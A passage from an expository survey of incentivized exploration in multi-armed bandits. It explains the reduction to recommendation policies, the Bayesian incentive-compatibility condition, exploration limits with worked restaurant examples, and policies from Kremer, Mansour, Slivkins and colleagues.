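The reduction entered this literature in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, where Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) studied two arms with fixed rewards and a planner who commits to a message policy. Their Lemma 1 states that for any mechanism there is a recommendation mechanism with the same expected average reward. They omit the proof because they describe the lemma as a special case of Myerson's 1986 theorem on multistage games. Later authors mostly cite them. For example, Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, restrict the planner to recommending arms by citing Kremer and colleagues and "a suitable version of the revelation principle".

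Mansour and colleagues, who also credit Kremer and colleagues, do the reduction in two steps. In their model, every message includes a recommended arm and may include other material, such as reviews or statistics. First, the principal replaces the recommended arm, if necessary, with one that has the highest expected reward given the whole message. Second, it removes everything else from the message. In the three-message example, "middle, try arm 2" first becomes "middle, try arm 1", because an agent who hears "middle" expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2. It then becomes "try arm 1".

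The first step is harder because the principal must work out what every message implies. Mansour and colleagues warn that this may take full knowledge of the prior and a great deal of computation. The second step, the averaging argument, requires no calculation.

### What "without loss" means

Economists say that restricting the principal to recommendations is "without loss of generality". In the proof, this means that for every pair of mean rewards, the induced policy produces the same joint distribution of choices and rewards over all rounds as the original policy. Any objective that depends only on the means, choices and rewards therefore has the same value under both policies.

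Lemma 1 of Kremer and colleagues concerns average reward, but the reduction to recommended arms also works for discounted rewards, worst-case regret and the probability that somebody tries arm 2 within ten rounds. It also works when the principal's interests differ from the agents', as with a shop that earns more from expensive products, because the shop's profit depends on what customers choose.

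The reduction also makes the search for a good policy manageable. The number of possible histories stays the same, but for each one the principal now chooses only a single number, the probability of recommending arm 2.

Merging messages can change what agents believe, which matters if the objective depends on those beliefs. An agent who hears "middle" expects 0.5 from arm 1, but expects 0.7 after the merged recommendation. A regulator who wanted diners to be well informed could not treat the two policies as equivalent.

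Recommending arms can also be more work for the principal than sending messages. A principal that publishes every review does no calculation, because each agent works out which arm to choose. To recommend that arm instead, the principal has to do the agent's reasoning itself, for every message and every round.

The result can also fail if the principal is wrong about the agents' priors, which Mansour and colleagues assume the principal knows exactly. In the example with uniform rewards, suppose the principal believes that arm 2's mean is 0.4 but the agents believe it is 0.15. If the principal publishes arm 1's reward, agent 2 tries arm 2 whenever that reward is below 0.15, which happens 15 per cent of the time. The induced policy, calculated from the wrong prior, recommends arm 2 whenever the reward is below 0.4. Given that recommendation, agent 2 expects 0.2 from arm 1, which is more than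 0.15, so the agent ignores the advice and never explores, as it sometimes would have if the principal had published the reward.

Finally, the proof assumes ideal reasoners, but real people may want evidence before they act on advice. Slivkins notes that the model leaves out this reluctance to follow unsupported recommendations. Bare recommendations are normal in some settings, though. Mansour and colleagues point to medical trials, where organizers try not to reveal interim results because patients and doctors might favour the leading treatment, which would damage the trial's statistical validity.

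### Why an ordinary bandit algorithm is not enough

Every induced policy is BIC, but an arbitrary bandit algorithm usually isn't, even though both send only the names of arms. Suppose an algorithm starts with arm 1 and alternates between the arms until the data separate them. In the example with uniform rewards, it would recommend arm 2 to agent 2 regardless of agent 1's reward. The recommendation therefore gives agent 2 no information, so agent 2 still expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, and takes arm 1.

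The reduction also applies to this algorithm, since the names of arms are messages. The induced policy recommends the arms that agents would choose after receiving those messages. Agent 2 takes arm 1, so the algorithm gets no data about arm 2 and keeps alternating. Every later agent knows this and also takes arm 1. The induced policy is therefore "always recommend arm 1", which is BIC and has a Bayesian regret of 0.2 per agent. The original algorithm's low regret depended on agents following its recommendations even when they had no incentive to.

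Slivkins describes the principal's problem after the reduction as finding a bandit algorithm that also satisfies a BIC constraint. Mansour and colleagues have a separate result, also called a reduction, that turns any bandit algorithm into a BIC one by hiding its exploration among many rounds of exploitation, which slows the algorithm down.

### When later agents see earlier messages

In the basic model each message is private, but the reduction still works if every agent can also read all the earlier messages. Under the original policy, agent t chooses after reading messages 1 to t. Under the induced policy, agent t reads recommendations 1 to t, each of which depends only on the messages up to its own round. Agent t therefore averages over sets of messages that all led to the same choice, as before.

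So a principal that must speak publicly can still limit itself to recommendations, but it may achieve much less than one that speaks privately. With the uniform rewards, a private principal can ensure that both arms have been tried by round 3. It sends agent 2 to arm 2 if arm 1 gave a reward below 0.7, and agent 2 obeys because arm 1's expected reward is then only 0.35. It sends agent 3 to arm 2 if arm 2 gave agent 2 a reward of 1, or if nobody has tried arm 2 yet. Agent 3 cannot tell which case applies, but averaged over both, the expected reward is about 0.69 for arm 2 and 0.61 for arm 1, so agent 3 obeys.

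This plan fails if agent 3 can see that agent 2 was sent to arm 1. Agent 3 then knows that arm 1's reward is at least 0.7 and that nobody has tried arm 2, and so refuses to try it.

No other public policy can guarantee exploration either. When recommendations are public, the first agent sent to arm 2 knows that nobody has tried it, and obeys only if arm 1's expected reward, given the recommendations so far, is below 0.4. This holds in whichever round exploration begins, so arm 1's reward must average less than 0.4 over all the cases in which anyone tries arm 2. Because that reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, those cases have a total probability of less than 0.8. So there is more than a 20 per cent chance that no agent ever tries arm 2, however many arrive. By the reduction, this applies to every kind of public message.

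Chakarov and colleagues consider a version of the example in which each agent has a 50 per cent chance of seeing the whole history. If the principal knows which agents have seen the history, it can recommend to each of them the arm they would take anyway and continue its original plan with the rest. If it does not know, it cannot predict what an agent will do after a given message, so the reduction to recommended arms no longer applies.

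### When agents do not know their place in the queue

The basic model also assumes that agents know which round they are in. Mansour and colleagues call this assumption "without loss of generality", but for a different reason. If a policy's recommendations are worth following in every round, they are also worth following for an agent who is unsure of the round, because that agent's expected gain is an average over rounds.

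The converse is false. In the example with uniform rewards and a hundred agents, the best plan is to send agent 1 to arm 2, then send everyone else to arm 2 if it paid 1 and to arm 1 if it paid 0. An agent who knows they are first will refuse, because arm 2 is worth only 0.4 to them. Suppose instead that each agent thinks all hundred places are equally likely. On average, the plan sends about 41 agents to arm 2, and all but the first go there because it has paid 1. An agent who hears "arm 2" therefore values it at about 0.99, against 0.5 for arm 1, and obeys.

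Kremer and colleagues explain why this works in general. An agent who is equally likely to be at any place in the queue wants what is best for the average agent, and so does the planner, so the planner can achieve as much as if it could give orders. They also study an intermediate case in which drivers know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. In the best policy, only the first driver in each period explores, and the outcome improves as the periods become longer. But drivers then have a reason to spend effort finding out their exact place. A planner who wants to avoid that waste may prefer the policy designed for agents who already know it.

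The reduction still holds when agents are unsure of their round. Such an agent averages over rounds as well as messages, and the recommended arm is best after each message the principal has merged, so it is also best on average. However, the principal needs to know what agents believe about their place in the sequence, because their choices depend on those beliefs.

Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, use the same uncertainty to avoid calculating the agents' choices. They start from swap regret, which measures, for each arm, how much more the rounds in which an algorithm recommended it would have earned with some other arm. If no other arm would have earned more, an agent who thinks all rounds equally likely cannot expect to gain by replacing one recommended arm with another. This is the obedience condition, averaged over rounds. It holds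 whatever the agent believes about the rewards, so the principal does not need to know the agents' beliefs, and those beliefs can differ.

Real algorithms have small positive swap regret, so obedience is only an approximate equilibrium. Each agent must also believe that every arm has a reasonable chance of being the best, since low average regret guarantees little about an arm the algorithm rarely recommends. If rewards change over time, agents must believe that the rewards change slowly.

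Agents can know roughly where they are in the queue. With T agents in total, it is enough for each to be unsure of their position over a stretch somewhat longer than √T. Ramalingam and colleagues' guarantee covers a customer who knows their position only to within about 500 places, but not one who is certain of being number 113,495.

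## When a recommendation is worth following

An agent who is told only "arm 2" doesn't know whether the evidence favours that arm or the principal wants somebody to test it. The agent should follow the recommendation if the chance of benefiting from the first case outweighs the risk of the second, which depends on the prior and the policy. Under some priors, no policy can persuade any agent to try arm 2.

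### The formal condition

Let recₜ be the recommendation to agent t, and let Cₜ₋₁ be the event that agents 1 to t − 1 all complied with theirs. A recommendation policy is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) if, in every round t and for every arm i that it recommends in that round with positive probability,

E[μᵢ − μⱼ | recₜ = i, Cₜ₋₁] ≥ 0 for every other arm j.

The policy is strongly BIC if the inequality is always strict.

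The expectation also depends on the prior, the policy and the round, all of which the agent knows. The prior and the policy together give the probability of each history and recommendation, and the round determines which histories are possible. When agent t hears "arm i", the agent rules out any history after which the policy cannot recommend arm i, and updates by Bayes' rule. In round 1 the history is empty, so agent 1 learns nothing from the recommendation and accepts only an arm with the highest prior mean.

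The condition includes the event Cₜ₋₁ because the principal's data come from earlier agents. In the last section's private plan for uniform rewards, the principal recommended arm 2 to agent 3 either because agent 2 had tried it and received a reward of 1 or because nobody had tried it. If agent 2 might have ignored the advice, agent 3 could not work out how likely each explanation was. We can check the condition round by round, starting with agent 1. If it holds in every round, then everyone obeying is an equilibrium.

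The difference between BIC and strongly BIC matters only for ties. BIC's weak inequality is enough if indifferent agents follow recommendations. Under Slivkins's rule, which gives ties to arm 1, agents follow a recommendation of arm 2 only if the inequality is strict. Agents follow a strongly BIC policy under either rule, but no such policy exists if the first agent is indifferent between the best arms.

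### With two arms, only arm 2 needs checking

The condition seems to require two checks per round, one for each recommendation. Mansour and colleagues credit Kremer and colleagues with the observation that the check for arm 2 is enough. Averaging over the two recommendations must give back the prior difference between the arms:

μ₂⁰ − μ₁⁰ = P(rec = 1) · E[μ₂ − μ₁ | rec = 1] + P(rec = 2) · E[μ₂ − μ₁ | rec = 2]

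The left side is zero or negative, because arm 1's prior mean is at least as high as arm 2's. If arm 2 is better on average when the principal recommends it, the last term is positive, so the other term must be negative. Arm 1 is then better on average when the principal recommends arm 1. Under the same condition, the principal cannot recommend arm 2 with certainty in any round, because the right side would then be positive.

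The last term is also the difference between the expected reward of an agent who always obeys and that of an agent who always takes arm 1. So with two arms, a policy is BIC exactly when obeying it is at least as good as ignoring it.

This equivalence fails with three arms. Mansour and colleagues describe BIC exploration as fair to agents because nobody expects less than they could get by choosing on the prior alone. But they point out that BIC requires more than this, since an agent may learn something from the recommendation and use it to pick a different arm.

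Suppose arm 1 is worth 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, arm 2 is always worth 0.52, and arm 3 is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of arm 1. A principal that knows all three values recommends arm 3 when arm 1 is worth 0.9 and arm 3 is worth 1, and otherwise recommends arm 1. An agent who always obeys expects 0.625, more than the 0.6 from always taking arm 1. But a recommendation of arm 1 lowers the agent's estimate of that arm, because the principal recommends arm 3 in some of the cases where arm 1 is worth 0.9. Given a recommendation of arm 1, the arm has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent takes arm 2 instead. The policy is therefore not BIC, even though agents would follow a recommendation of arm 3 and the principal never recommends arm 2.

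With K arms, the general test therefore compares each recommended arm with every other arm, which takes up to K(K − 1) comparisons per round. Some policies need fewer. Mansour and colleagues introduce arms one at a time, and the principal recommends either the arm under test or the arm that looks best on the evidence collected before that stage. An agent who is recommended any arm other than the one under test knows that it looks best on that evidence, so only the arm under test needs to be compared with each of the others.

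### Gain and loss

For two arms, let X be the expected advantage of arm 2 given everything the principal has seen:

X = E[μ₂ − μ₁ | history]

The recommendation depends only on the history and the principal's coin flips, so by the law of iterated expectations the agent can average X over the histories that lead to "arm 2". Some of those histories have X above zero, and the principal is exploiting. In the others it is exploring at the agent's expense. So

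P(rec = 2) · E[μ₂ − μ₁ | rec = 2] = gain − loss,

where the gain is the probability that the principal recommends arm 2 with X > 0, times the average of X in those cases. The loss is the probability that it recommends arm 2 with X ≤ 0, times the average shortfall. The recommendation is BIC when the gain is at least as large as the loss.

In *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Cohen and Mansour (2018) distinguish roughly three reasons why the principal might recommend arm 2. In their main model, rewards are fixed, arm 1 pays −1, 0 or 1, and every other arm pays −1 or 1 and has a negative mean. The principal may already have seen arm 2 pay 1. It may have seen arm 1 pay −1, which gives an untried arm 2 the higher expected reward. Or it may have seen arm 1 pay 0, in which case the agent would do better with arm 1 and the principal is exploring for the benefit of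 later agents.

The conflict arises only when arm 1's reward is 0. If the reward could only be −1 or 1, agents would willingly try the next arm after a −1 and would have no need to try it after a 1, even if every result were public.

For example, suppose arm 1 pays −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The prior means are 0.2 and −0.4. Let p be the probability that the principal recommends an untried arm 2 after arm 1 has paid 0. The table shows what each explanation adds to the agent's balance, assuming agent 2 faced the highest possible p.

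| Explanation for "arm 2" | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 has already paid 1 | 0 | +0.105 |
| Arm 1 paid −1 and arm 2 is untried | +0.06 | 0 |
| Arm 1 paid 0 and arm 2 is untried | −0.24p | −0.18p |
| Highest p the agent will accept | 1/4 | 7/12 |

Agent 2's gain is the 0.1 chance that arm 1 paid −1, times the 0.6 by which arm 2's mean then exceeds it. Agent 3 accepts more exploration than agent 2, because by then the principal may have found out that arm 2 is good. Policies that run over many rounds can use this increase to explore more.

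### How much exploration the gain allows

Suppose the principal recommends arm 2 whenever X > 0 and, with a fixed probability p, whenever X ≤ 0. Write G for the largest possible gain, the average of X counting negative values as zero. Since X averages μ₂⁰ − μ₁⁰ over all histories, its negative part must average G + μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰. Obedience therefore requires G ≥ p · (G + μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰), or

p ≤ G / (G + μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰).

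Chakarov and colleagues work out a case where the limit is tight. Arm 1's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both rewards are fixed once drawn, and the principal knows arm 1's reward when agent 2 arrives. Arm 1's reward is below arm 2's mean of 0.1 one time in ten, and it then falls short by 0.05 on average, so G = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The prior means differ by 0.4, so p can be at most 0.005/0.405 = 1/81.

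The same result follows from the agent's expected advantage on hearing "arm 2":

E[μ₂ − μ₁ | rec = 2] = (0.005 − 0.405p) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

At p = 1 per cent, an agent told to take arm 2 expects to gain about 0.009 by doing so rather than taking arm 1, so the agent follows the recommendation. At 2 per cent, the agent would expect to lose about 0.026 and takes arm 1 instead. At exactly 1/81, the two arms have equal expected rewards, so the policy is BIC but not strongly BIC. Under a BIC policy, agent 2 therefore tries arm 2 at most one time in nine, compared with one in ten if the principal published arm 1's reward.

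The 1/81 limit applies only if p is the same for every reward of 0.1 or more. The principal can explore more often by recommending arm 2 whenever arm 1's reward is below some threshold, so that it explores only when arm 1 is at most slightly better. Agent 2 then values arm 1 at half the threshold and obeys as long as this value is below 0.1. The threshold can therefore be almost 0.2, and agent 2 tries arm 2 almost one time in five.

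Both policies give the agent a gain of 0.005 to offset the losses from exploring. The agent loses 0.45 on average when the policy explores at random, so that policy can explore only about 1.1 per cent of the time. The average loss is 0.05 when the policy explores only if arm 1's reward is between 0.1 and 0.2, so that policy can explore 10 per cent of the time.

### From 40 to 80 per cent

Suppose arm 1 is worth 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, and arm 2 has a mean of 0.5, independently of arm 1. The principal knows arm 1's value and wants agent 2 to try arm 2. If it reveals the value, agent 2 tries arm 2 only when arm 1 is worth 0, which is 40 per cent of the time. If it says nothing, agent 2 always takes arm 1.

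Slivkins finds the best the principal can do when arm 1 has a low value v_L and a high value v_H, with arm 2's mean between them. The probability that agent 2 tries arm 2 can come as close as we like to

(v_H − μ₁⁰) / (v_H − μ₂⁰).

Here that is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, twice the figure for full revelation.

No policy that agent 2 obeys can recommend arm 2 with probability above (v_H − μ₁⁰)/(v_H − μ₂⁰). Let q be the probability of the message "arm 2" and m the expected value of arm 1 after that message. After the message "arm 1", the expected value of arm 1 is at most v_H. These two expected values, weighted by the probabilities of the messages, must average to the prior mean μ₁⁰. So μ₁⁰ ≤ q·m + (1 − q)·v_H, which gives q ≤ (v_H − μ₁⁰)/(v_H − m). Agent 2 obeys the message "arm 2" only if m is below μ₂⁰, so replacing m with μ₂⁰ raises the right-hand side and gives the stated bound.

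The best policy makes both limits as tight as possible. The principal always recommends arm 2 when arm 1 is worth 0, and does so slightly less than two thirds of the time when arm 1 is worth 1. An agent who hears "arm 2" thinks there is just under a 50 per cent chance that arm 1 is worth 1, and so slightly prefers arm 2. An agent who hears "arm 1" is certain that it is worth 1. Slivkins chooses these beliefs first and then constructs messages that produce them. Any pair of beliefs that averages to the prior belief works, and here 0.8 × 50 per cent + 0.2 × 100 per cent gives the original 60 per cent. The same formula gives the limit of two thirds for the restaurants with fixed rewards of 0.8 or 0.4, and in both examples the tie-breaking rule keeps the principal just short of the limit.

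This exploration lowers agent 2's expected reward. With full revelation, agent 2 would expect 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Under the best persuasion policy, it expects just above 0.6, the reward it could get by ignoring the principal. The difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is G, which in general is how much an agent would gain from seeing the whole history. A BIC policy can give up all of this gain to explore, but no more.

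### When nobody will ever try arm 2

If G is zero, the principal has nothing to offset the loss from exploring. Until somebody tries arm 2, the principal's only data are outcomes of arm 1, so those outcomes alone must be able to make arm 2 look better. For some finite number n, the prior must satisfy

P( E[μ₂ − μ₁ | n outcomes of arm 1] > 0 ) > 0.

Mansour and colleagues prove that no strongly BIC policy ever reaches arm 2 unless some run of arm 1 outcomes would make arm 2 look better. Suppose no such run exists. Agent 1 takes arm 1. If the first t agents have all taken arm 1, the principal has seen only t outcomes of arm 1, and its message to agent t + 1 can depend only on those outcomes and on coin flips. Arm 2's expected advantage given the message is therefore an average of numbers that are all zero or negative, so agent t + 1 has no strict reason to take arm 2. The same reasoning applies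 to every later agent. The only exception is an exact tie, when an indifferent agent might try arm 2. By the reduction to recommendations, no other kind of message would help.

The condition is also sufficient. If some run of n outcomes would make arm 2 look better, G is positive after n rounds, and the principal can recommend arm 2 with a small positive probability even when arm 1 looks better. Slivkins proves that agents will still want to follow the recommendation at any exploration probability below G/3, whatever the principal wants exploring agents to do.

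More data on arm 1 cannot lower G, since the principal could ignore the extra outcomes. Suppose agents began by thinking that every quality of restaurant 1 between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and all of them have since heard about three good dinners there and no bad ones. After g good dinners out of n, an agent expects the next one to be good with probability (g + 1)/(n + 2), so restaurant 1's prior mean is 4/5. Restaurant 2's prior mean is 0.5, and its quality is independent of restaurant 1's. The principal now watches further dinners at restaurant 1.

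| New dinners seen at restaurant 1 | G | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 1/379 |
| 10 | 0.0026 | 1/118 |
| No limit | 0.0063 | 1/49 |

Three bad dinners lower restaurant 1's expected quality to exactly 0.5, the same as restaurant 2's, so a principal who has seen only three dinners never has evidence that restaurant 2 is better. A fourth bad dinner lowers it to 4/9. The probability of four bad dinners in a row is only 1 in 70, but that is enough to let the principal recommend restaurant 2 one time in 379 when restaurant 1 still looks at least as good. Even a principal who knew restaurant 1's quality exactly could explore only one time in 49. Exploration is therefore possible but slow when agents already have strong beliefs about arm 1.

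For independent arms, the condition simplifies to P(μ₁ < μ₂⁰) > 0, meaning arm 1 must have some chance of being worse than arm 2's prior mean. Kremer and colleagues explain why in their model with fixed rewards. If arm 1's reward can never be below arm 2's prior mean, every agent knows that all earlier agents took arm 1, whatever the principal recommended, and does the same. Suppose restaurant 1's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0.6 to 1, and restaurant 2's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nobody ever tries restaurant 2, although it is better half the time, and the average loss is 0.1 per agent.

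When the arms are correlated, the simpler test can mislead. Mansour and colleagues describe a hopeless case in which μ₁ is independent of the difference μ₁ − μ₂. For example, one branch of a restaurant chain might be worth 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and a second branch either 0.2 more than the first or 0.3 less, also with equal probability. The prior means are 0.5 and 0.45. If branch 1 turns out to be worth 0.3, branch 2 looks better by the simpler test, since 0.3 is less than 0.45. But a value of 0.3 at branch 1 also lowers the expected value of branch 2 to 0.25. Whatever diners report from branch 1, branch 2 remains 0.05 worse on average, so agents would never follow a recommendation to try it, even though it is better by 0.2 half the time.

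If branch 2 had the same four values (0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9) with equal probability, but independently of branch 1, its expected value would be 0.45. A value of 0.3 at branch 1 would then make branch 2 the better choice by 0.15, and the principal could start to explore.

### Several arms

With three or more arms, an agent who hears "arm 3" compares it with each alternative separately. Suppose arms 1 and 2 are independent, and each is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Arm 3 has a mean of 0.55. The principal knows the values of arms 1 and 2, and recommends arm 3 if and only if exactly one of them is worth 1. An agent who hears this recommendation knows that one of the other arms is worth 1 but not which one, so it expects each to be worth 0.5 and takes arm 3.

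For independent arms, *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* gives a condition on pairs of arms. Arm i satisfies it if

P(μⱼ < μᵢ⁰) > 0 for every other arm j,

so that every rival has some chance of being worse than arm i's prior mean. Sellke and Slivkins call this pairwise non-dominance. They prove that, when rewards are good or bad, a BIC policy can try all the arms that meet the condition within a fixed number of rounds, and that no BIC policy can ever try an arm that fails it.

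The impossibility proof follows the two-arm argument. Suppose arm j's worst possible value is at least μᵢ⁰. Because the arms are independent, arm i's expected reward given the history stays at μᵢ⁰ until somebody tries it. Arm j's expected reward is always above its worst possible value, so no agent would choose arm i over arm j.

That last step needs a technical assumption that rules out arms whose mean reward is either 1 or one other fixed number. If an arm's mean is either 0.5 or 1, a single bad outcome proves that it is 0.5. An agent could then be indifferent between that arm and an untried one with a mean of 0.5.

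A single rival can rule out an arm. If restaurant 1's quality lies between 0.6 and 1, a restaurant with a prior mean of 0.5 will never get a visitor, however bad the other restaurants are. A restaurant with a prior mean of 0.7 can get one if each of its other rivals might also be worse than 0.7.

Checking pairs of arms is enough because the arms are independent. If each rival has some chance of being worse than μᵢ⁰, there is also some chance that all of them are, and enough data on them could then make arm i look best. With nine rivals that each have a 10 per cent chance of being worse, the chance that all of them are is one in a billion. The condition therefore ensures that exploration is possible, but not that it is fast, and Sellke and Slivkins use policies that do not wait for all the rivals to look worse at once.

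No comparable explicit test exists for more than two correlated arms. In 2016, Mansour, Slivkins, Syrgkanis and Wu designed an algorithm that tries every arm any Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) policy could try, but it gives no formula for identifying those arms in advance.

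## Policies that meet the constraint and what they cost

The principal needs a bandit algorithm that meets the BIC constraint. Most standard algorithms don't, but the constraint does not change how fast regret grows with the number of agents, T. Mansour and colleagues reach the usual rate of about √T, with an extra constant that depends on the prior and can be enormous.

### The optimal policy for two fixed rewards

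Kremer and colleagues solve the simplest case exactly. Two independent arms have fixed rewards μ₁ and μ₂, so one visit to an arm reveals its reward. Agent 1 takes arm 1, and the principal then decides which later agent, if any, should be the first to try arm 2. Once the principal knows both rewards, it sends every remaining agent to the better arm.

The optimal policy is a rising list of thresholds θ₂, θ₃, θ₄ and so on. Agent t is the first to try arm 2 if μ₁ lies between θₜ₋₁ and θₜ. Each threshold follows from the one before it, because the agent's gain and loss must balance:

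E[(μ₂ − μ₁)⁺ · 1{μ₁ ≤ θₜ₋₁}] = E[(μ₁ − μ₂⁰) · 1{θₜ₋₁ < μ₁ ≤ θₜ}]

Here (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The left side is agent t's gain from the cases in which somebody has already tried arm 2 and found it better. The right side is the loss from the cases in which agent t is the first to try arm 2. Nobody has tried arm 2 before agent 2, so θ₂ is the threshold below which the values of μ₁ average μ₂⁰.

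The two sides are equal because the principal could use any slack to improve the policy. Suppose agent 3 would accept a little more exploration and agent 4 is due to explore. The principal can move part of agent 4's exploration to agent 3. In those cases, agent 4 gets the better of two known arms instead of an untried one, and nobody else is affected.

Exploration starts with low values of μ₁ because, as the previous section showed, the same gain can offset more exploration there. Arm 2 is also most likely to turn out better in those cases, so exploring them gives later agents the largest gain, which makes the next round of exploration possible.

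In the paper's example, μ₁ is uniform on [−1, 5] and μ₂ is uniform on [−5, 5], so the prior means are 2 and 0. Agent 2 follows a recommendation of arm 2 as long as the values of μ₁ that trigger it average no more than 0, which gives a threshold of θ₂ = 1. If arm 1's reward is r, later agents expect to gain (5 − r)²/20 from switching to arm 2 when it is known to be better. Integrating this over the distribution of μ₁ up to θ gives a total gain of (216 − (5 − θ)³)/360. Exploring when μ₁ is between θ and θ′ reduces expected reward by (θ′² − θ²)/12. For agent 3, the gain is 152/360, or about 0.422. Setting the loss equal to this gain gives θ₃² = 1 + 12 × 0.422 = 6.07, so θ₃ = 2.46.

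| Agent | Gain from what earlier agents found | Threshold | Chance of being the first to try arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 2.46 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 3.57 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.592 | 4.45 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 5 | 0.09 |

The article gives a threshold of 3.23 for agent 3 and says that agent 4 covers the rest, but both claims are wrong. The appendix calculates agent 3's gain given that agent 2 explored and arm 2 proved better, but then multiplies it by only the probability that agent 2 explored, leaving out the one-in-two chance that arm 2 proved better. Even with this error, the appendix's equation gives 3.34, not 3.23. With a threshold of 3.23, an agent 3 who hears "arm 2" would expect to lose about 0.68 by obeying, and so would take arm 1. The error does not affect the theorems, which rest on the constraint and not on the example.

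If the principal published μ₁ instead, agent 2 would try arm 2 only when μ₁ was negative, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody would ever try it. Under the threshold policy, somebody always tries it by round 6. The delay lowers the agents' combined reward by only about 0.23, however many agents there are, compared with what they would get if a planner could order agent 2 to try arm 2.

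### How many agents have to explore

In general, the number of exploring agents has a bound that does not depend on T. The losses from exploration, summed over all agents after agent 2, come to μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰. Each of these agents except the last bears a loss equal to its gain, which is at least agent 3's gain, α, so the total limits how many agents can explore. Kremer and colleagues state the bound as (μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰)/α, which is 4.7 in the example, although exploration runs to agent 6. Their proof supports a bound of (μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰)/α + 3. With either bound, the average loss per agent compared with a planner who can give orders shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

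With few agents, some exploration is not worth doing even if an agent would agree to it. If μ₁ is 4.9, for example, arm 2 can be better by at most 0.1. Agent t should explore only if the expected benefit to the T − t agents who follow exceeds the agent's own loss. With a hundred agents in the example, this limits exploration to values of μ₁ up to about 4.07. Agent 5's range ends at that limit, so agent 6 never explores. When μ₁ is higher (about 15 per cent of the time), nobody tries arm 2.

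All this assumes that agents know their place in the queue. Agents who think every place equally likely will accept whatever a planner with full control would choose. In the example, a little uncertainty about position is enough. Suppose agents 2 to 6 know that they come after agent 1 but not in what order. The principal recommends arm 2 to the first of the five, whatever reward arm 1 gave, and the better arm to the other four. The first loses 2 on average by exploring, and the other four gain 0.6 each on average, or 2.4 in total. An agent who is equally likely to be any of the five therefore gains on average by obeying. With four agents instead of five, the others would gain only 1.8 in total, less than the first agent's loss, so the agents would refuse.

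Payments could also persuade agents to explore. Kremer and colleagues note that a planner with a budget should spend all of it on agent 2 and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. Here a payment of 2 would persuade agent 2 to try arm 2 in every case.

### Several arms with fixed rewards

Cohen and Mansour found the optimal policy for any number of arms in the restricted model described earlier, where arm 1 has three possible rewards and every other arm has two. In an extension, arm 1's reward can be any value between −1 and 1.

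In the earlier example from that model, once arm 1 had yielded 0, agent 2 would accept a 1/4 chance of being the explorer, agent 3 would accept a 7/12 chance if agent 2 had not explored, and agent 4 would accept exploring for certain if neither had. The principal can therefore choose the explorer by drawing one random number between 0 and 1. Agent 2 explores if the number is below 0.25, agent 3 if it is between 0.25 and 0.6875, and agent 4 if it is higher.

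With three or more arms, the single draw matters more. The policy uses it to pick one possible explorer for each untried arm, and these must be different agents, which independent coin flips in each round would not guarantee. The policy also explores the arms in order of how good they look beforehand, finishing with each before starting the next. Keeping every agent's constraint tight could have forced the principal to start on arm 3 before it had learned about arm 2. Cohen and Mansour show that their way of randomizing avoids this, and that the policy maximizes total reward and finishes exploring as early as possible.

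### Hiding exploration among exploitation

When rewards are noisy, one agent's reward is weak evidence of an arm's average, and the exact optimum is unattainable. Kremer and colleagues adapt their thresholds by treating a block of agents as one agent and using the block's average reward in place of a fixed reward. The regret of this version grows roughly as T^(2/3). Over a million agents that is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 1,000 for a method whose regret grows as √T. The regret is higher because the policy fixes the amount of exploration in advance, while a better algorithm stops testing an arm sooner when it is obviously bad.

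Mansour and colleagues start from a simpler building block. To collect k outcomes of arm 2, the principal chooses a phase length L and proceeds as follows.

1. It recommends arm 1 to the first L agents, or to the first k if k is larger.
2. It works out which arm now has the higher expected reward. This becomes the exploit arm.
3. It divides the next kL agents into k phases of L. In each phase it picks one agent at random and recommends arm 2 to that agent.
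4. It recommends the exploit arm to everyone else.

An agent who hears "arm 2" knows which phase they are in, but not whether they are the one picked at random or whether arm 2 is the exploit arm. The previous section's limit on the exploration probability applies, with p = 1/L, so the agent obeys if

L ≥ 1 + (μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰)/G,

where G is again the gain from seeing the data on arm 1. The exploit arm stays the same through all k phases, so what the explorers find cannot leak into later recommendations and upset the calculation.

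In the previous section's example, restaurant 1 had three good dinners on record, and ten new dinners there allowed the principal to have one diner in 118 explore, so L = 118. To collect 20 reports on restaurant 2, the principal needs 118 diners for the first step and 20 × 118 for the phases, or 2,478 in all. Only 20 of them explore, and the rest are needed to hide which ones do.

Slivkins gives a version without phases. In each round the principal explores with a small probability ε and otherwise exploits, choosing the exploit arm using only data from exploration rounds. The same ε works in every round, because G cannot fall as those data accumulate.

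### Converting any bandit algorithm

The principal can use the hidden round to run one step of any bandit algorithm, instead of always recommending arm 2. This is the basis of Mansour and colleagues' conversion. The principal first collects k outcomes of every arm, bringing in the arms one at a time. Then, in each phase of L agents, it recommends the algorithm's next choice to one agent picked at random and passes that agent's reward back to the algorithm. It sends the other L − 1 agents to the arm with the highest expected reward given all the data from earlier phases. The algorithm's only input is the rewards of its own choices, so it runs exactly as it would alone, but at 1/L of the speed.

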